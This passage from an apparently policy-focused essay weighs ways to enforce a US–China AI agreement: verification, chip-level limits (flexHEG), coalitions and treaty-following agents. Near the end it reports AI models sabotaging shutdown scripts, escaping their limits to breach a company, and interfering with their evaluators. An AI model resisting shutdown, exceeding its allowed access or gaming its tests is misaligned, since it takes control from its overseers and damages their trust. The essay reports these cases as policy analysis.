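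This works only where a country can turn from one power to the other, for example when it chooses whose AI models to buy. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a medium-sized training run, so China couldn't help an Indian company that the US had refused. Letting the technical body's own staff approve these runs would remove that problem. Other members should also have a vote on definitions such as "incident", since they will have to report incidents too.

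### Would China keep an agreement?

Some American critics have the opposite worry, that joint control wouldn't restrain China at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an agreement would bind the US far more than China, because American institutions would enforce it as law while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. They also say China wants everyone else to slow down because it is behind in AI models and chips.

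The second argument depends largely on the first. If China complied with a freeze, it would stop falling further behind, which is worth something, but it would still be behind. It could overtake the US only by cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that China would cheat is mostly historical. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the other parties knew but did nothing. Automatic penalties are meant to prevent that failure to respond, and the case doesn't show that violations are impossible to detect.

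The Soviet Union also had a poor record of compliance. In 1983, for example, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Outsiders eventually got the violation reversed, but a six-year wait between detection and admission would be far too long for AI.

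Dodge and Hochberg also cite smuggling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. China never agreed to the American export controls, so evading them doesn't show that it would break a treaty it had signed. But the case shows how hard chips are to track. This is just as much a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal that the US deny chips and other inputs to China and its allies. They think American and allied control over those inputs could last about ten years at best.

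The American legal system does make cheating harder, because a secret project would have to survive leaks, lawsuits and questions from Congress. But a president can leave an agreement openly, as President Bush did with the missile defence treaty in 2002 and President Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018. Chinese commentators want proof that the US would be bound too. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that an account linked to Chinese state media wrote in September that substantive talks could begin only after the US had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

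Verification is the other main objection. David Sacks, one of Trump's leading AI advisers, told Fox News in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press reports no evidence from him that verification is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg do give a reason, which is that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no visible change. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) Their argument is strong against policing every use of AI but weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors can count chips and check how long they ran.

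Sacks is therefore mostly right about small clusters and research, at least with today's tools, but too pessimistic about large data centres. A trial would provide better evidence. The US and China could each open one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors, and each centre's owner could secretly add false entries to its register of jobs. If the inspectors missed most of the false entries, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

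Other critics doubt China's regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, and critics of the plan say China has none. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a prized AI company might protect it in the same way.

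An agreement could work even if Chinese regulators weren't independent, as long as outsiders could check their work. The IAEA already inspects some of China's civil nuclear plants alongside Chinese bodies that answer to Party-led ministries. American regulators aren't always independent either, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule of November 2026.

### A pact that doesn't need trust

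Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that the US and China won't trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that they agree only on preventing catastrophes that would hurt both, such as losing control of an AI that can copy itself. They wouldn't have to agree about censorship, surveillance or how fast AI should advance.

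Instead they would choose early warning signs and decide in advance which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appeared. Wagman's examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in computing. She thinks verification can be imperfect as long as cheating is easy enough to detect, and has serious enough consequences, that complying is the better choice.

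A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose each power values the present balance at 1, winning the AI race at w, and either losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If one power breaks the agreement, the race resumes. There is a probability c that it ends in catastrophe, and otherwise the cheat wins with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

(1 − c) × q × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the cheat wins 75 per cent of the time, both powers should comply when they put the risk of catastrophe above about 11 per cent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) reports a close result from a fuller model. If winning is worth 3, the risk has to exceed 56 per cent. But if inspectors catch the cheat so early that it wins only 60 per cent of the time, a power that values winning at 1.5 should comply even if it sees no risk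 of catastrophe.

Much of the disagreement between Wagman and the sceptics may be about these numbers. Nobody can measure how much Chinese leaders value winning, but faster inspections would reduce the advantage of cheating first, however much they value it.

Wagman's warning signs still leave room for self-serving judgements. Inspectors can measure growth in computing, but experts may disagree about whether a model has become better at manipulating its tests. Each government will be tempted to see warning signs in its rival's laboratories before its own. The pact should therefore use numerical thresholds where it can and leave the other judgements to evaluators from several countries.

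One way to penalize cheating is to copy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. Assessors from other countries review each member, and FATF publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat those countries as riskier. Even members can be listed, as Turkey was from 2021 to 2024. A similar list for AI could make lenders and chip suppliers wary of a country that failed its inspections. It would put much less pressure on the US and China, because few banks or suppliers could give up doing business with them.

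### A coalition led by one power

A single leader doesn't have to wait for its main rival to agree. Gibbons and Herzog credit American persistence with bringing many states into the NPT. Indonesia showed little interest in joining until it wanted nuclear reactors and found that the US had made them hard for non-members to buy. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988 under American pressure, after buying Chinese missiles of a type designed to carry nuclear warheads.

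Two such coalitions have begun to form in AI, though neither has an AI limit to enforce. The US leads Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains with countries including Japan, the UK and Australia. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, among them Russia and Pakistan.

Two coalitions may compete for members by asking less of them. Gibbons and Herzog describe this in the nuclear trade, where Russia and China have offered help to countries, such as Egypt, that hadn't accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections. Similarly, a country that lost access to American chips because it had hidden a training run might buy Chinese ones.

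A leader that has treated its rival as an opponent will also find it hard to win the rival over later. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development, but in the same essay he asked the US to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning about "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

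A coalition could still be a useful first stage if its leader opened its laboratories to the same inspectors as everyone else's and published entry conditions that any country, including its rival, could meet. The American and Chinese groups could also adopt the same inspection standard and recognise each other's results, so that a country that failed an inspection would gain nothing by switching groups.

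### Limits built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would add a tamper-resistant security processor to each AI chip. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, the processor would apply rules to whatever the chip was doing. For example, it could block a training run above an agreed ceiling unless the model had passed certain safety checks. The same rule would apply to American, Chinese and Brazilian runs, and no government could decide to overlook a violation.

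Governments would still have to write the rules, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no clear mechanism could ensure the rules were fully neutral. Suppose 15 states have one vote each and a new rule needs ten. Ten states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one of the others, and the targeted state would need five allies to block it. The US and China would therefore probably each insist on a veto, and new rules would then be no stricter than the less cautious of the two would accept.

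The rules would also need regular updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each version expires after a set period, such as three months. The chip then locks unless its owner installs a new version signed by all the approving governments. One government could refuse to sign until the others made an unrelated concession. Letting a majority extend the old version would prevent this. But if one government could extend it alone, it might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping its own chips on the old ones.

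Governments would have even more discretion if they could switch off particular chips. Suppose a chip needs an operating licence, which any of five governments can sign. Each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an innocent country for political reasons, whatever the others do. If the licence needs all five signatures, the country has a 41 per cent chance of losing its chips. If one signature is enough, the risk is only one in 100,000, but a guilty country also needs only one government to sign. It would have a 41 per cent chance of keeping its chips even if each government had a 90 per cent chance of refusing it.

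To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest guaranteeing some minimum uses of chips that no government could block. Chips would always work in small clusters and could always run a model that the authorities had once approved as safe.

Countries would have to trust the hardware as well as the rules. Two rival blocs could each make a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also test a random sample of chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand and someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

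A country that found a way around the rules would have an unusually large advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement may be more stable if chips only report what they are doing, since the victims of cheating could then respond at once. But flexHEG is still a proposal, and governments would need another method for the millions of chips already in use.

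### AI agents that follow treaties

Chips are better at enforcing limits on training than limits on use, because the harm often depends on what people do with the results. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests restricting use by having states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The article presents this as a self-enforcing commitment. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids and an official ordered one, the agent would refuse, and no government would have to decide whether to punish an attack.

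Somebody would still have to decide what the treaty means. The US–China understanding on military AI, for example, does not specify which military actions count as major, so an agent would have to work this out. The article considers letting agents apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which begin with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context. A treaty could instead have its own rules of interpretation and its own court or arbitrators.

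If each state trained its own agents, it could teach them to interpret the treaty in its favor. A shared body could reduce this risk by testing every state's agents on the same cases and publishing the answers it expected. The body would have a good deal of discretion, but would exercise it before anyone knew which government would benefit.

A state could also use ordinary agents for forbidden work and show inspectors only the obedient ones. FlexHEG chips might help by proving which model a data centre is running. The article also recommends treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government can't escape responsibility by blaming its software.

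Today's agents don't follow rules reliably enough for this. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, which Dodge and Hochberg cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. It still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In July 2026, newer agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their limits and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Wagman notes that they had also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

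### Does neutrality cost effectiveness?

The strongest argument against a neutral enforcer is that only a power with something to gain will take on the burden of enforcement. The history of the NPT gives this argument some support. Gibbons and Herzog describe the US as the treaty's main enforcer. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, started the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gibbons and Herzog also quote Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA official, who says that the greatest achievements in nuclear inspections came only with American and Soviet or Russian support.

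This history shows that enforcers need to care about the rule, but it doesn't show that they need to benefit from hurting the target. When Taiwan sought technology for separating plutonium in 1976, the US threatened to cut off nuclear, military and economic help. Taiwan was a friend, and the US had nothing to gain by weakening it. A government that fears an AI catastrophe would have a similar reason to act against its friends. But concern about the rule can give way to other interests, as it did in the 1980s when the US needed Pakistan as a partner.

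Gibbons and Herzog also argue that unfairness is the most pronounced threat to the NPT. Frustration with slow disarmament helped produce a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, which took effect in January 2021. Gibbons and Herzog fear that some states may come to prefer it to the NPT, and that divided members will be less willing to enforce the NPT's rules.

So far there is little sign that unfairness makes countries leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By 2021 North Korea was the only state to have withdrawn, and it wanted nuclear weapons. Unfairness has done more to stop members from accepting new duties. By October 2021, 137 states had concluded the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, but Brazil and Egypt had not. Brazil wants the nuclear powers to disarm first, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. No state with the stricter agreement in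 force had ever been caught cheating, although this may be partly because states likely to cheat don't sign.

A neutral enforcer can respond to more violations than a more powerful self-serving one if its fairness keeps more countries in the agreement. The following figures are invented and assume that violations are spread in proportion to AI chips. A self-serving enforcer that responds to 80 per cent of violations within an agreement covering 60 per cent of the world's chips responds to 48 per cent of all violations. A neutral enforcer that responds to 60 per cent of violations within an agreement covering 90 per cent of chips responds to 54 per cent. If unfairness drives away only countries with few chips, however, the self-serving enforcer's agreement might cover 95 per cent of chips, and it would then respond to 76 per cent of all violations.

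An AI agreement therefore depends most, for now, on treating the US and China even-handedly, because either could take a huge share of the chips with it if it left. Fairness to smaller countries will matter more if dangerous AI needs less computing in future, since more of them could then break the limit.

Neutrality is also much easier to achieve for some tasks than for others. An independent agency can count chips and judge violations without an army or a large market, but penalties need the support of powerful states. The US–Iran memorandum divides the work this way, with the IAEA checking a deal that the US wants kept. An AI agreement could do the same and fix the penalties in advance. The great powers might still refuse to apply them, but they would have to refuse openly.

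### How the options compare

The ratings assume that each option would run the whole process by itself.

| Option | Neutrality | Capacity to act | Acceptable to Washington? | Acceptable to Beijing? | Acceptable to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | High if its head and budget are secure | Low, it can report violations but not punish a great power | Low, Trump opposes global regulation | Medium, China favours a UN role but might resist intrusive inspections | High, most would have a say |
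| Joint US–China control | Medium between the two, low towards everyone else | High against smaller states, low against each other | Low to medium, the two are talking but Trump's advisers doubt verification | Medium, it would have equal status but fears rules that bind only China | Low, they would obey rules they couldn't change |
| Coalition led by one power | Low, the leader can exempt itself and its friends | High against dependent states, low against the rival power | High if the US leads, low if China does | High if China leads, low if the US does | Mixed, members gain access to technology but depend on the leader |
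| Rules built into technology | High once the rules are set, but their authors may be biased | Low now, potentially high after years of development | Low to medium, other governments could block updates to American chips | Low while American companies design the best chips | Medium, the rules would apply equally but the great powers would probably control them |
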